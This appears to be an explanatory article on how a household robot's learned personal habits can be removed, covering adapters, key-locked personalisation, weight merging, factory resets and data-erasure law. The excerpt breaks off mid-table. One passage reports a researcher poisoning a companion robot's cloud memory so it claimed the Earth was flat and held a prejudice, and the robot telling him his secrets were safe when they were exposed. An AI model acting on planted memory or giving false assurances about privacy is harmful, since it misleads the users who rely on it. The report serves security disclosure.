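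Suppose the base policy lets go of a plate 60 cm above the floor. A's adapter lowers this by 30 cm, so that the plate lands in the low cupboard. B wants the plate on a shelf at 150 cm. Because B is correcting a robot that lets go at 30 cm, B's adapter learns to add 120 cm. If the owner deletes A's adapter, the robot lets go at 60 + 120 = 180 cm, well above the shelf. In a real network the adapters' contributions don't simply add, because each layer feeds the next. An early mistake can also put the robot in situations that no adapter has trained on, which may be why the success rate fell so far.

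Pathak and Krishna report this result briefly, for one training procedure and very small networks, so the figures may not hold for a VLA. But the mechanism does not depend on network size.

A designer could avoid the problem by training each adapter alone. While B is using the robot, the software would load only W₀ + D(B), both when the robot acts and when it trains. B's adapter would then learn to add 90 cm to the base policy's 60 cm, and deleting A's adapter would not affect B's.

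The arrangement would also protect B's corrections, because B would always be correcting a robot that A had never influenced. Even a nudge would contain nothing from A's adapter. After A left, B's robot would be the same as if A had never lived there, apart from any effect A had on the home itself, such as leaving all the plates in the low cupboard.

Separate adapters have drawbacks in daily use. The robot has to identify whose instructions it is following, and the software must pick one adapter when A and B are both in the kitchen. Each user also starts from the factory policy, so B gains nothing from the time A spent on the stiff drawer.

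Nobody appears to have deleted one user's adapter from a robot and measured what the other users lose. Outside robotics, *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes systems whose components train on separate subsets of the data, so that an operator can remove a record by switching off the layers that learned from it. In robotics, *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes close to the layout needed, with a library of LoRA policies for a single robot, all built on one shared baseline. However, its adapters are for different tasks rather than different users, and it measures only training success, memory and computation.

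In other designs, adapters are meant to work together. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a VLA in which a gate blends a short-term and a long-term LoRA pathway according to the task, so that the robot can learn new skills without losing old ones. Deleting one pathway would probably cause problems with the other.

Another possibility, which Pathak and Krishna did not try, is to switch adapters off at random during training so that none depends on the others. This might keep the robot working after a deletion, but the other users would still have given some of their corrections to a robot running A's adapter.

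### A key that unlocks personal behaviour

An adapter is easy to delete, but it is also easy to copy. *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (Christie, Parekh and Losey, 2025) points out that anyone who obtains a person's LoRA weights also obtains the behaviour. The paper's alternative, PRoP, gives each user a key, such as a password. The robot acts as that user taught it when given the right key, and should act like the general policy when given a wrong key or none.

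The software first turns the password into a string of bits. A small network, the key encoder, converts the bits into a list of numbers δ, with one number between −1 and 1 for each feature in a chosen hidden layer of the policy. The policy then multiplies each feature by its number. Without a key, a layer that receives the features z outputs

f(W z + b)

and with a key it outputs

f(W diag(δ) z + b)

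where b is the layer's bias, f is its activation function, and diag(δ) is a matrix with the numbers δ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose a layer has two features, z = (2, 1), that feed one output, the height in centimetres at which the robot lets go of a plate. The weights are 60 and 30, and this example omits b and f. Without a key, the output is 60 × 2 + 30 × 1 = 150, the height of the shelf. If A's key gives δ = (0.5, −1), the features become (1, −1) and the same weights produce 60 − 30 = 30, the height of the low cupboard.

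To make the robot's behaviour depend on the key, training minimises the sum of two errors: how far the robot departs from each user's preferences when given that user's key, and how far it departs from the general behaviour when given any other key. Christie and colleagues estimate that one pass over all eight-character passwords would take more than 500 years, so they train on a sample of wrong keys that includes slight variations on real keys, random keys, and the empty key.

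PRoP's training changes the policy's own weights as well as the encoder's, so without a key PRoP only approximates the base policy, and how closely depends on that training. An adapter leaves W₀ unchanged, so removing it restores the base policy exactly.

Christie and colleagues compared PRoP with two alternatives, a plain network that takes the key as an extra input and a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a network that compresses its input into a few hidden variables before choosing an output. They used three kinds of simulated problem, with results averaged over 100 experiments:

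- an imitation task in which the personal version moves the robot to a point offset from the usual goal;
- a reaching task for a robot arm, which the policy learns from rewards;
- a digit-recognition task in which the personal version shifts every answer by a fixed amount.

The researchers report that PRoP did significantly better than both alternatives in every setting and with every kind of key, although they also describe it as generally on a par with the plain network on the simpler imitation tasks. It revealed less of the personal behaviour when given a key that was wrong by a single bit. They trained every network in these simulations from scratch, so the results don't show how well PRoP preserves an existing general policy. The networks had about 50,000 weights in the imitation task and 100,000 in the reaching task. The researchers also tried the method on a small text model, but not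 on a VLA.

In the user study, 12 participants each chose a password and ordered a sandwich on a website. The researchers trained all three kinds of policy on each order, and a UR-10 robot arm assembled sandwiches using the participant's key, a random key and a key with one wrong bit. Participants then tried to identify the sandwich made with their key. PRoP had the best average score for personalisation, but its lead was not significant over every alternative. It also leaked least on average, but the paper claims a significant difference only from the CVAE. The study did not establish an advantage over the plain network, though with 12 participants it could have missed one.

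PRoP hides A's preferences from B, as its designers intended. If A moves out and never enters the password again, B may see no sign of A's preference for the low cupboard. However, the preference remains in the weights of the policy and the encoder, and anyone who types A's password will bring it back.

How well the key hides the habit depends on what an attacker can do. The sandwich study used 32-bit keys, of which there are about 4.3 billion. Someone who has copied the weights and can test a thousand keys a second would try them all in about 50 days, and would find the right one sooner if A chose an obvious password. Longer keys would make that search impractical but would not make a weak password harder to guess.

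An engineer could revoke A's key by training the robot further, treating that key as a wrong one, until the robot responded to it with the general behaviour. Someone would still have to check whether the weights held any other trace of A. Christie and colleagues did not test this kind of revocation.

### Full fine-tuning and merging

Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, so the personalisation isn't stored separately. If the manufacturer has kept a copy of the base weights, it can restore them, which removes the personalisation as exactly as dropping an adapter does. The copy takes up more space than an adapter, about 14 gigabytes for a model of OpenVLA's size at two bytes per weight.

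Removing A's training becomes harder once B has also taught the robot. If the engineer saved the weights before and after A's training, they could subtract the difference from the current weights to try to remove A's part and keep B's. But B's training started from the weights produced by A's training, so the subtraction may fail in the same way as deleting one of several adapters that were trained together.

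Merging is a milder operation that keeps part of what the robot has learned. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, average the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

merged weights = (1 − m) × base weights + m × fine-tuned weights

This is the base policy at m = 0 and the fully fine-tuned policy at m = 1. It is meant to let a robot learn a new task from a few demonstrations without getting worse at everything else.

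The main tests used a real Franka arm and a VLA called π0-FAST-DROID. The arm learned to wipe a whiteboard from about 50 demonstrations and to put plates in a drying rack from about 100. In the same setting as the demonstrations, the usual fine-tuning methods, including LoRA, succeeded 70 to 80% of the time. When the researchers changed the objects, backgrounds or camera views, those methods succeeded only 30 to 50% of the time. The merged policies reached more than 60% with the plates and nearly 80% with the whiteboard. On 44 other tasks, they did as well as the base policy. Each test of a policy on a new task had only ten trials, with partial credit for unfinished attempts, so small differences between methods mean little.

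Most of the merged policies on the real arm used m = 0.5, and the best values in the LIBERO simulator were between 0.7 and 0.9, so these policies kept at least half of the weight change from fine-tuning. In the simulator, merging only the language-model part of the VLA worked about as well. That version leaves the fine-tuned weights of the vision encoder and the part that produces the movements unchanged.

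Yadav and colleagues measured whether the robot completed its tasks, but did not measure whose way of doing them it followed. Merging succeeds when the robot keeps what it learned from the new demonstrations, so if A gave those demonstrations, the robot may well keep A's habits too.

Nor does a later merge dilute an earlier one. Yadav and colleagues also taught the robot several tasks in turn, each time fine-tuning the merged policy and merging again. Let A's training change the base weights W₀ by D(A), so that the first merge gives W₀ + m·D(A). B's fine-tuning starts there and adds D(B), and the second merge gives

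(1 − m)(W₀ + m·D(A)) + m(W₀ + m·D(A) + D(B)) = W₀ + m·D(A) + m·D(B)

A's part stays as large as before unless B's training happens to counteract it. In the experiment, a robot that learned the plates first and the whiteboard second remained much better at the plates than one trained without merging. This is good for a skill, but a previous owner's habits would persist in the same way.

The best evidence on how much of a personal style survives comes from Tcheng and Zhu. They multiplied their trained adapters by a factor between 0 and 1, which has the same effect as merging. At full strength, one adapter with 256 numbers raised the carrying height by 65 mm on average, but the robot succeeded in only 54% of attempts at tasks outside the adapter's training. At a factor of 0.60, success on those tasks returned to 93%, compared with 96% for the base policy, and the robot still carried objects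 32 mm higher than the base policy did, about half the original increase.

The share that remains depends on how the adapter was trained. This one was trained with GRPO, which works out which actions in an attempt helped or hurt. Tcheng and Zhu trained another of the same size with an evolutionary search, which keeps the best of many random variations. They then scaled both down until success on the other tasks reached 90%. The GRPO adapter kept 56% of its effect on carrying height, and the evolutionary one kept 8%. An engineer therefore cannot tell from m how much of A's behaviour is left, and only m = 0 guarantees that none is.

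The table compares the designs for a robot from which someone wants to remove A.

| Design | What the robot stores | How to remove A | What else the robot loses | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text profile | A note that the software adds to requests | Delete the note | Nothing | Whether policies follow such notes, in simulation (Li and colleagues) |
| Style value | One number, z | Return z to its default, including the current value | Nothing | Accuracy of the style in one simulated and one real task (Robledo and colleagues) |
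| One adapter | A small set of weights beside the base policy | Stop adding it | Every skill learned through that adapter | Strength and side effects of tiny adapters, in simulation (Tcheng and Zhu) |
| Several adapters that train together | One adapter per user | Delete A's adapter | Almost all ability, in the one robot test | Success on Arm3 fell from 76% to 2% (Pathak and Krishna) |
| Several adapters that each train alone | One adapter per user | Delete A's adapter | The skills A taught, which only A could use | Apparently nothing on robots |
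| Key (PRoP) | A's behaviour, within the policy and the key encoder | Withholding the key only hides it | Nothing, but A's behaviour stays in the weights | Small simulations, and 12 people with a UR-10 arm (Christie and colleagues) |
| Full fine-tuning | One set of changed weights | Restore a saved copy of the base weights | Everything that anyone has taught the robot | Restoring the copy is exact and needs no test |
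| Merging | An average of base and fine-tuned weights | Merging only weakens A's influence | Part of what the robot has learned | Task success on a real arm (Yadav and colleagues); half of a style left at 0.60, in simulation (Tcheng and Zhu) |

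## What a reset deletes and what the law requires

When A sells the household robot, returns it to the manufacturer or moves out, the first step is a factory reset. How much the reset removes depends on where A's traces are stored, and some of them are not on the robot.

| Trace | Household example | Where it usually is | What resetting the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | A's name, and A's permission to control the robot by phone | The manufacturer's servers | May unpair the robot, but the account remains |
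| Maps and settings | The floor plan, no-go zones, a speed limit | The robot, often with a copy in the cloud | Deletes the robot's copy |
| Voice and video records | A's spoken requests, film of the kitchen | The robot, the servers or both | Deletes the robot's copy |
| Conversation memory | "Keeps plates in the low cupboard" | The robot or the servers | Deletes it only if it is on the robot |
| Weights on the robot | The habit of going behind the sofa | The robot | Removes the habit only if the reset restores the factory weights or drops A's adapter |
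| Cloud copies | A backup of the map or the memory | The servers | Nothing |
| Models trained on uploaded data | The manufacturer's next base policy | The servers, and later other people's robots | Nothing |

If a reset clears the map and settings but not the fine-tuned weights, B's robot will start with a blank floor plan but still go behind the sofa. If A's recordings also remain in the replay buffer, the robot will train on them again when it learns from B's first round of corrections. Even a reset that erases everything on the robot can fail if the robot downloads A's profile when it reconnects to the cloud.

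### What manufacturers tell their customers

Narwal, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, tells customers that clearing the data deletes the robot's maps, its records of past cleaning, settings such as no-go zones and schedules, command histories, any voice control records, and "any personalized preferences stored in the robot's memory". Clearing the data also unpairs the robot from its primary and secondary users. The button is labelled "Device authorization cancelled", which someone selling the robot could easily take to mean only unpairing.

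If a vacuum cleaner stores all its preferences as settings, the list may cover everything personal on the device. But Narwal promises deletion only "from the robot" and doesn't mention copies on its servers or learned weights. If a later vacuum learned from its owner by adjusting its weights, the owner couldn't tell from the word "preferences" whether a reset returned those weights to their original values.

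The question is more pressing for NEO, a humanoid home robot from the American company 1X. Pre-orders opened in October 2025, and according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, some American customers should receive theirs by the end of 2026. On its *NEO* product page, 1X advertises a memory that "retains information to personalize your experience" and a model called Redwood that learns and repeats chores. EQT, an investor in 1X, promises in *Meet NEO, the Robot Ushering In The Age of The Home Robot* that each robot will learn its owner's preferences, such as where things go in the house. 1X does not explain on the product page whether such preferences would be stored in the memory or in Redwood's weights.

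If the user's behaviour went into the weights, restoring the factory weights would not be difficult. ChoZan's *NEO Home Robot* describes a version of Redwood with 160 million weights that runs on the robot's processor. At two bytes per weight, a factory copy would take about 320 megabytes, so 1X could keep one on every robot.

1X issued two legal documents when orders opened, and neither mentions a reset. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) deals mainly with contact details, payments and cookies on the company's website. It says that, depending on where they live, people may have a right to have personal information deleted if the company no longer needs it "for lawful purposes". The policy does not mention the robot's video, its memory or models trained on either.

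1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) forbid buyers to resell the robot or pass it on to anyone else. This would prevent some handovers, but 1X also rents NEO out by the month, so it will presumably get some robots back. A couple who share a robot can also separate without selling it. The terms leave further details to a separate contract at purchase.

According to AiNews, NEO works locally by default and does not store personal data. 1X says that the sensor data it receives to carry out a request "isn't stored". These statements are hard to reconcile with NEO's memory, which retains information about its owner, unless they apply only to 1X's servers.

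TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes 1X as saying that owners who don't want to help improve NEO "can always opt out". Opting out stops 1X from using more of A's data for training, but the quoted assurance does not cover models already trained on that data. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer whom TechRadar consulted, called such training "virtually impossible to completely unwind".

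NEO also makes it harder to say whose data a recording is. When the robot doesn't know how to do a chore, a 1X employee with a virtual-reality headset can steer it at a time the owner has agreed to, and Redwood learns from the session. This is a takeover correction, as described earlier, by someone who doesn't live there. The recording contains the employee's movements, but also A's kitchen and the cupboard A asked for. If a company deleted only the recordings in which A steered the robot, it would miss this one.

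### A companion robot with its memory in Beijing

Eilik and Eiliko are pocket-sized robots that hold spoken conversations with their owners. In October 2026, the security researcher Sammy Azdoufal showed that most of the processing for these conversations happens outside the device. According to Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats*, the robot sends speech to servers in Beijing run by its maker, Energize Lab. Software there transcribes the speech and passes the text to Qwen, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, then sends the reply back as a synthetic voice.

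Azdoufal found about 8.3 million conversations stored as readable text. Every night the system used them to build household profiles with 24 categories of information, including names, ages, addresses and family relationships. Almost 32,000 of the profiles related to children.

The robot's memory and the instructions for its personality were also on the company's servers, and anyone could get into some of those systems without a login. Azdoufal edited a robot's memory until it insisted that the Earth was flat. In another test, he gave the robot a prejudice against people with green hair, and it repeated that prejudice. He could also replace the language model and the voice with no sign to the owner that they had changed. A second owner of such a robot could therefore inherit behaviour that nobody in the first household had taught it.

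Resetting the device alone could not affect any of this. What B would notice depends on how Energize Lab files its records, which Cybernews does not report. If the memory is linked to A's account, B can start fresh with a new account, but A's conversations stay in Beijing. If it is linked to the robot's serial number, the robot might keep calling B by A's name.

Habits stored this way are easy to remove, provided nobody has trained a model on the conversations. But only the company can remove them, and the owner can't check whether it has. Asking the robot doesn't help. It told Azdoufal, "Your secrets are safe with me," when he asked whether his conversations were confidential.

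A should therefore deal with the cloud data before resetting the robot. A should switch off data sharing, delete recordings and memories through the app, and write to the manufacturer to ask it to erase the rest and to say whether a reset restores the factory weights. A reset that unpairs the robot, as Narwal's does, should come last, because the app may then no longer show A the records that remain.

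### Deleting records

The law is clearest about records. In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people require an organisation to erase personal data about them "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies. Two would often fit A's case: the company no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for, or A has withdrawn consent and the company has no other legal basis for using them. The company normally has a month to respond, and it can refuse if, for example, it needs the data for a legal claim. Film of A's kitchen and a profile under A's name are plainly personal data, so a manufacturer that holds them must delete them when a ground applies and no exception does.

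A cannot use the right to erasure against B, because the GDPR does not cover individuals' purely personal or household activities. If A's data never left the robot, the manufacturer may have nothing to erase either, and A's only real protection is to reset the robot before handing it over. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, advised in its 2021 guidelines on connected cars that the sale of a car should trigger the deletion of personal data that are no longer needed. The guidelines don't cover robots, but their reasoning fits robots well.

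The United States has no general federal right to deletion. A litigator writing on Mondaq finds no coherent federal framework for home robots and counts about 20 state privacy frameworks that a manufacturer would have to follow. California's privacy act, with some exceptions, lets consumers require a business to delete personal information it collected from them. The business must also pass the request on to its service providers. Federal rules on children's privacy let parents demand that an online service delete data it collected from a child under 13.

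Article 47 of China's Personal Information Protection Law also contains a right to deletion, and the government now plans rules specifically for humanoid robots. On 2 December 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited comments on a proposal to develop a mandatory ethics standard, with a comment period from 3 to 9 December. According to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), the standard would require companies to delete data within set time limits and to irreversibly erase everything on a robot when it is scrapped. Each robot would also need a unique, tamper-proof identifier.

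None of this is in force. The ministry is consulting on whether to start the project, according to unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026). 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026) reports that the ministry has allotted 18 months to each of nine planned standards, so this one might be ready around mid-2028.

The reported proposal requires complete erasure when a robot is scrapped, but does not mention resale. A resold robot would come under the time limits for data, which are still unknown. The identifier could help a manufacturer find every cloud record for a resold robot, but it would also permanently link that robot to its former owner.

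### Changing weights

It is disputed whether a right to erasure covers what a policy has learned. The answer depends largely on whether the weights themselves contain personal data.

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board held that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone, using any means they are reasonably likely to use, could extract personal data about the people in its training data or obtain such data by querying it. Regulators have to judge this case by case. The Board also held that a model designed to reproduce information about a particular person, such as one fine-tuned on someone's recordings to imitate their voice, cannot be anonymous.

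An adapter that is stored under A's account and meant to make a robot act as A likes looks rather similar. Anyone with the robot can ask it to put the plates away and watch where it goes. If such weights are A's personal data, Article 17 covers them just as it covers a recording. In a January 2025 report, Kris Shrishak discusses retraining and machine unlearning as ways to carry out erasure requests. The Board commissioned the report, but it does not bind regulators.

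On the narrow reading, weights contain statistical patterns and no personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority took this position on large language models in a July 2024 discussion paper. It concluded that people can demand the erasure of a model's inputs or outputs, but not of the model itself. The GDPR also lends this reading some support, because withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. If A agreed to the training and the resulting weights reveal nothing about A, the company has done nothing wrong and has no data in the weights to erase.

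The broad reading seems stronger for an adapter that learned only from A, and the narrow reading for a base policy trained on a thousand homes. The answer may also depend on who holds the weights. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the EU's Single Resolution Board, that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who has them. The test is whether the holder can reasonably identify the person. By that reasoning, A's adapter could be personal data for the manufacturer, which knows whose account it came from, but perhaps not for a stranger who bought the robot from a dealer.

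American law partly supports both readings. Since January 2025, California law has recognised that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information", which favours the broad reading. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also made companies delete whole models. In 2021, the photo app Everalbum had to destroy algorithms built on its users' pictures, after the FTC accused it of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2023, the home-camera company Ring had to delete models derived from customers' videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully.

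But both orders settled allegations of misconduct. They don't establish that A can make a manufacturer change a model after willingly letting it use recordings. They do suggest that a manufacturer takes a risk if it advertises a complete reset but keeps the data.

EU regulators have a similar power. Under Opinion 28/2024, they may order a company that trained a model unlawfully to erase the offending data or, where that is not possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole model. Under Article 47 of the Chinese law, if deletion is technically difficult, the company must stop using the information for anything except storage and security. If the weights count as personal information, the company would seem to have to stop running the policy, which may be worse for B than retraining it.

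Even under the broad reading, the law requires less than A may want. The Board's test is whether somebody can learn something about A from the model, and a policy can pass that test while still behaving as A taught it. If the robot moves at 0.3 metres per second in B's house and nothing connects that speed with A, the GDPR gives A no clear right to have it changed. B, who wants a faster robot, has no right to erasure either, because the data were never about B.

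## Deciding what must go and what must stay

Before an engineer changes the household robot, somebody has to decide whether to remove everything a particular person taught it, including the good habits, or just one habit, whoever taught it.

### Two requests that can conflict

Suppose A taught the robot to put plates in the low cupboard, to open a stiff drawer, and to stay at least a metre from the top of the stairs. Under the factory policy, the robot passed 30 centimetres from the stairs. C, who shared the home with A and now shares it with B, also taught the robot to use the low cupboard.

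If A withdraws, the robot should go back to struggling with the drawer and passing the stairs at 30 centimetres. It may well keep using the low cupboard, because it also learned that from C's recordings and C hasn't asked for anything to be removed. If B asks for the cupboard habit to be removed, C's recordings matter as much as A's, but the robot's behaviour at the drawer and the stairs should stay the same.

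The two requests call for opposite edits at the stairs. Suppose the robot still cuts the corner sometimes, and B wants it to stop passing close to the stairs. The engineer needs A's recordings as examples of what to do, and the edit should move the robot farther from the drop. Removing A's data puts the same recordings in the forget set and brings the robot 70 centimetres closer. An operator who grants A's request should therefore have someone else teach the robot to keep its distance from the stairs before it drives near them again.

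Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, define the two aims by the model that a perfect edit would match. Let D be all the training data, S the examples in the request, and S* every example in D that shows the behaviour. Then

removing the examples = matching a model trained on D without S

removing the behaviour = matching a model trained on D without S*

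The aims are the same if S already contains every example of the behaviour. This was true in an experiment by Li, Zhang and colleagues, which used 130 demonstrations of a robot arm moving a cup. Thirty of them taught the arm to let go in the wrong place, and the request covered exactly those 30. In the household, A's plate recordings are only part of S*, because C made some too.

Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" means. Triantafillou and colleagues use it for removing behaviours and call the removal of examples "untraining". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, make much the same distinction but want "machine unlearning" to mean only the removal of specified data, and would use other words, such as "suppression" or "editing", for the rest. When researchers report that a robot has "unlearned" something, readers should check which policy they used as their standard of comparison.

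A request to remove a behaviour must also specify how much to remove. Yoon and colleagues give the example of making a language model forget how to build bombs, which could mean blocking step-by-step instructions or a good deal of chemistry. Similarly, "Stop going behind the sofa" leaves open whether the robot may go there to fetch a toy, or when somebody is standing in the middle of the room. *Behavior Uncloning* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) settles this by labelling each way of doing a task as acceptable or not, so that a robot may, for example, hand over a knife handle-first but not blade-first. An attempt counts as a success only if the robot completes the task in an acceptable way, so a robot that avoids the sofa by leaving the plates on the table would fail.

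Removing a person needs no such boundary, but it can mean changing behaviour that the recordings don't show. Yoon and colleagues describe a model that is trained on worked maths solutions without permission and then stops answering those problems. If the solutions also made it better at other hard problems, their influence is still there. Similarly, A's lessons with one stiff drawer may have taught the robot to brace itself and tug at every tight door. Removing A should remove that habit too, unless a robot trained without A would do the same.

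### Four possible targets

An engineer could aim for any of four policies, which differ even in a case as simple as the robot's speed. Suppose the factory speed was 0.5 metres per second and A taught the robot to move at 0.3. B, who wants 0.8, then nudged it five times with α = 0.3. As before, assume that the policy learns exactly the speed recorded in each round and that a fresh policy learns the average of its corrections. The robot now moves at 0.72.

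| Target | What it is | Speed (m/s) | Who can build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | The robot as it left the factory | 0.50 | Anyone with a copy of the factory weights |
| Retrained reference | A policy trained afresh on all the recorded data except A's | 0.61 | An operator who has kept the recordings |
| Rerun reference | The robot that would exist if A had never taken part and B had met a different robot | 0.75 | Only a researcher whose users are programs |
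| B's wishes | A policy that does what B wants | 0.80 | Anyone who can ask B |

Applying B's five nudges to a robot that starts at 0.5 gives the rerun reference, 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.7⁵ = 0.75. In this example, the retrained reference is farther from the rerun reference than the present robot is, because B's recordings contain so much of the slow behaviour left over from A.

When A asks an operator to remove A's influence, the natural goal is the rerun reference, the robot that A never affected. The retrained reference is the closest substitute that an operator can define from stored data, and Li, Zhang and colleagues use it as their standard. They call an edit a deletion only if the edited policy acts like the retrained one, even when that makes it worse at the task, and an auditor finds no more evidence of the removed demonstrations in the edited policy than in the retrained one. If A was the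 only teacher, both references are the same as the base policy, apart from chance differences in training.

B's wishes are the right target for a behaviour request, but they are a poor test of whether A's influence has gone, because B has opinions only about situations that have come up. Requiring the robot never to do what A liked is the opposite mistake. If a robot that had never met A would use the low cupboard half the time, the edited robot should too. Pathak and Krishna therefore subtract the rerun reference's preference match from the edited policy's. A positive result means that the robot has kept too much of the removed user's habits, and a negative result means that the edit went too far.

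Matching a model trained without S* may not satisfy B either. A policy trained without any demonstration of the route behind the sofa might still take it one day because the floor is clear there. The edit would have worked by the definition in Triantafillou and colleagues' paper, even though the robot still went behind the sofa.

### When the two references differ

The retrained and rerun references use different data if A changed what other people recorded. Pathak and Krishna used a control experiment to test how much this matters, in which users always corrected the original base policy instead of the robot that earlier users had taught. No user's corrections could depend on another's, so the recordings were the same ones a rerun would have produced.

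With takeover corrections in Delivery2D, the distance between the two references was 0.0038 in both the normal experiment and the control. The gap therefore came mainly from the order of the sessions, which training in one pass mixes together, rather than from influence between users. With nudges at α = 0.3, the distance was 0.0047 in the normal experiment and 0.0023 in the control, so the other users' altered corrections contributed to the gap. On Arm3, the control reduced the distance from 0.0070 to 0.0052 for takeovers and from 0.0085 to 0.0035 for nudges.

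An operator with real users cannot compute the rerun reference, however good the records are. The log contains what B did when the robot came round the sofa at 0.3 metres per second, but not what B would have done if the robot had come straight across the room at 0.5 and nearly hit the coffee table. Pathak and Krishna could run their programs again, and they gave every remaining session the same random numbers as before.

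Requests for removal can depend on each other too. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026), a paper on machine unlearning in general, discusses a reference that leaves out one person's data from the start but keeps everyone else's requests unchanged. If that person's request prompted someone else's, the reference no longer describes the world without them. Suppose A withdraws and persuades C to withdraw too. Without A, C would never have asked, and C's recordings would still be in the training data. The operator then has to choose between a reference that leaves out both people, which covers both requests at once, and one that leaves out only A and keeps C's recordings.

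### Action distance and the noise floor

Once there is a reference, the engineer needs a way to measure how far the edited robot is from it. Action distance puts two policies in the same situations and averages the difference between their actions:

d(π₁, π₂) = average over situations s of ‖π₁(s) − π₂(s)‖

The bars stand for the length of the difference, so if one policy moves the gripper left by 3 millimetres and the other moves it forward by 4, the distance is 5 millimetres. Pathak and Krishna used 500 situations that the rerun reference had visited and 500 in which the removed user had corrected the robot. In Delivery2D the actions are velocities of at most 0.05 per step.

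To find the noise floor, the researchers retrained the reference with three new random seeds and averaged the new versions' distances from the original. Suppose those distances are 0.0028, 0.0031 and 0.0031, which average 0.003. If the edited policy lies 0.0039 from the reference, it is 0.0039 / 0.003 = 1.3 noise floors away. A result of 1 would mean that the edited policy is as close to the reference as the retrained versions are on average.

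Whether 1.3 is a good score depends on how far the robot was from the reference before the edit. Suppose the unedited robot was 0.0045 away, or 1.5 floors. The edited robot then keeps 0.0039 / 0.0045 = 87% of the original distance, while even a perfect edit would keep 0.003 / 0.0045 = 67%. The edit failed to remove the other 20 percentage points. In the simulation, the unedited robots were only 1.0 to 1.75 floors from the reference, so it was hard to tell a good method from a useless one. The researchers therefore compared methods on the same 20 seeds and measured habits directly.

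An average can also hide a difference at the moment that matters. Two policies may grip, lift and drive almost identically and differ only when they turn towards the cupboard or the shelf. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore measured each part of the movement separately. For one of their policies, three independently retrained copies differed by 1.81 units where the right and wrong movements diverge, but by 7.27 near the end. The floor for all parts together was 3.77. If an edited policy differed by 3.6 units at the point of divergence, that would be below the overall floor but about twice the floor for that point.

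An operator can measure a floor for the retrained reference by repeating the training with different random seeds, which requires only the stored data and some computing time.

### Putting the sets together

To remove A's influence, the forget set should contain A's own demonstrations and corrections, as well as recordings made on A's behalf, such as those of a company employee steering the robot to A's cupboard. B's nudges belong in the retain set even though they contain some of A's influence, because deleting them would remove B's teaching as well.

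This requires records that connect people, recordings and versions of the policy. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes open-source software that keeps much of this history for laboratories. Before each round of training, the software freezes the list of recordings, and it links the resulting policy to that list and to the policy it came from. It is meant to make repeated training easier to manage, but an engineer could also use the links to find every version trained on A's recordings, provided those recordings were labelled with A's name.

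For a behaviour request, somebody must label recordings by what the robot does in them, though software could help. In a test on 500 recorded attempts at 25 tasks, *RoboLineage* identified the outcome correctly in 96% of cases and the stage at which an attempt failed in 88%. Agreement between people was 97% for outcomes and 91% for failure stages. Recognising a habit may be harder than recognising a failure, so an engineer should still check the labels.

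The boundary set protects behaviour that resembles the unwanted habit. Ranjan and Polyzou build theirs by searching the other data for scenes or instructions that look similar to each example in the forget set, leaving out anything that shows the unwanted behaviour itself. They also pair each forget example with its nearest permitted neighbour, so that training can push the two apart. Their results depend on how well the three sets are chosen.

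Take the request to stop putting plates in the low cupboard. B still wants pans in that cupboard, and the robot needs the same grip and lift to put plates on the shelf. If the engineer treats A's whole recording as unwanted, the edit may damage all of these. It is better to divide the recording:

| Part of the movement | What else needs it | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Grip the plate and lift it from the table | Putting plates on B's shelf | Retain set |
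| Turn towards the low cupboard with a plate | Nothing B wants | Forget set |
| Open the cupboard and lower the arm | Putting pans away | Boundary set, using recordings with pans |

Wang and colleagues use a small classifier to select which moments to edit. They train it to estimate which method of doing the task is in progress. The edit uses a moment from an unwanted recording only if the classifier gives the unwanted method a probability below one half, which roughly means that the robot could still do the task differently. Once the robot has committed to one method, pushing it towards the other does less to change its choice and is more likely to spoil the movement. Separate training on acceptable recordings protects the grip and lift that both methods share.

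An engineer who is removing A as a person cannot keep parts of A's recordings in this way. All of them go into the forget set, including those of the grip, so the robot keeps the grip only if it also learns it from the factory's, B's or C's recordings.

### Who taught the robot a behaviour?

Sometimes the operator knows what the robot does wrong but not whose teaching caused it. Pathak and Krishna define a user's true influence on a behaviour as the change that would result from rerunning history without them:

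influence of user v = behaviour of the present robot − behaviour of the rerun without v

If the robot uses the low gap on 60% of trips, but would use it on 35% without A, A's influence is 25 percentage points. The researchers tested whether an operator could estimate such influence from the log, using Delivery2D with six users whose preferences they drew at random. The users took turns, and each had three sessions. The behaviours were the drop position, the use of the low gap and the speed.

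Four estimates of a user's effect on the robot's behaviour were compared. The first retrains the robot on the other users' sessions in their original order (a replay) and measures how the behaviour changes. The second retrains it with one of the user's sessions left out at a time and adds up the changes. The third is quicker, and uses the stored weight changes to estimate how far each would move the behaviour. The simplest counts the corrections that pushed the robot in a given direction, by comparing the user's recorded action with what the robot was about to do.

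The score was a rank correlation between the estimated and true orders of the six users, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Estimate | Takeovers | Nudges (α = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each user by replay | 0.25 | 0.32 |
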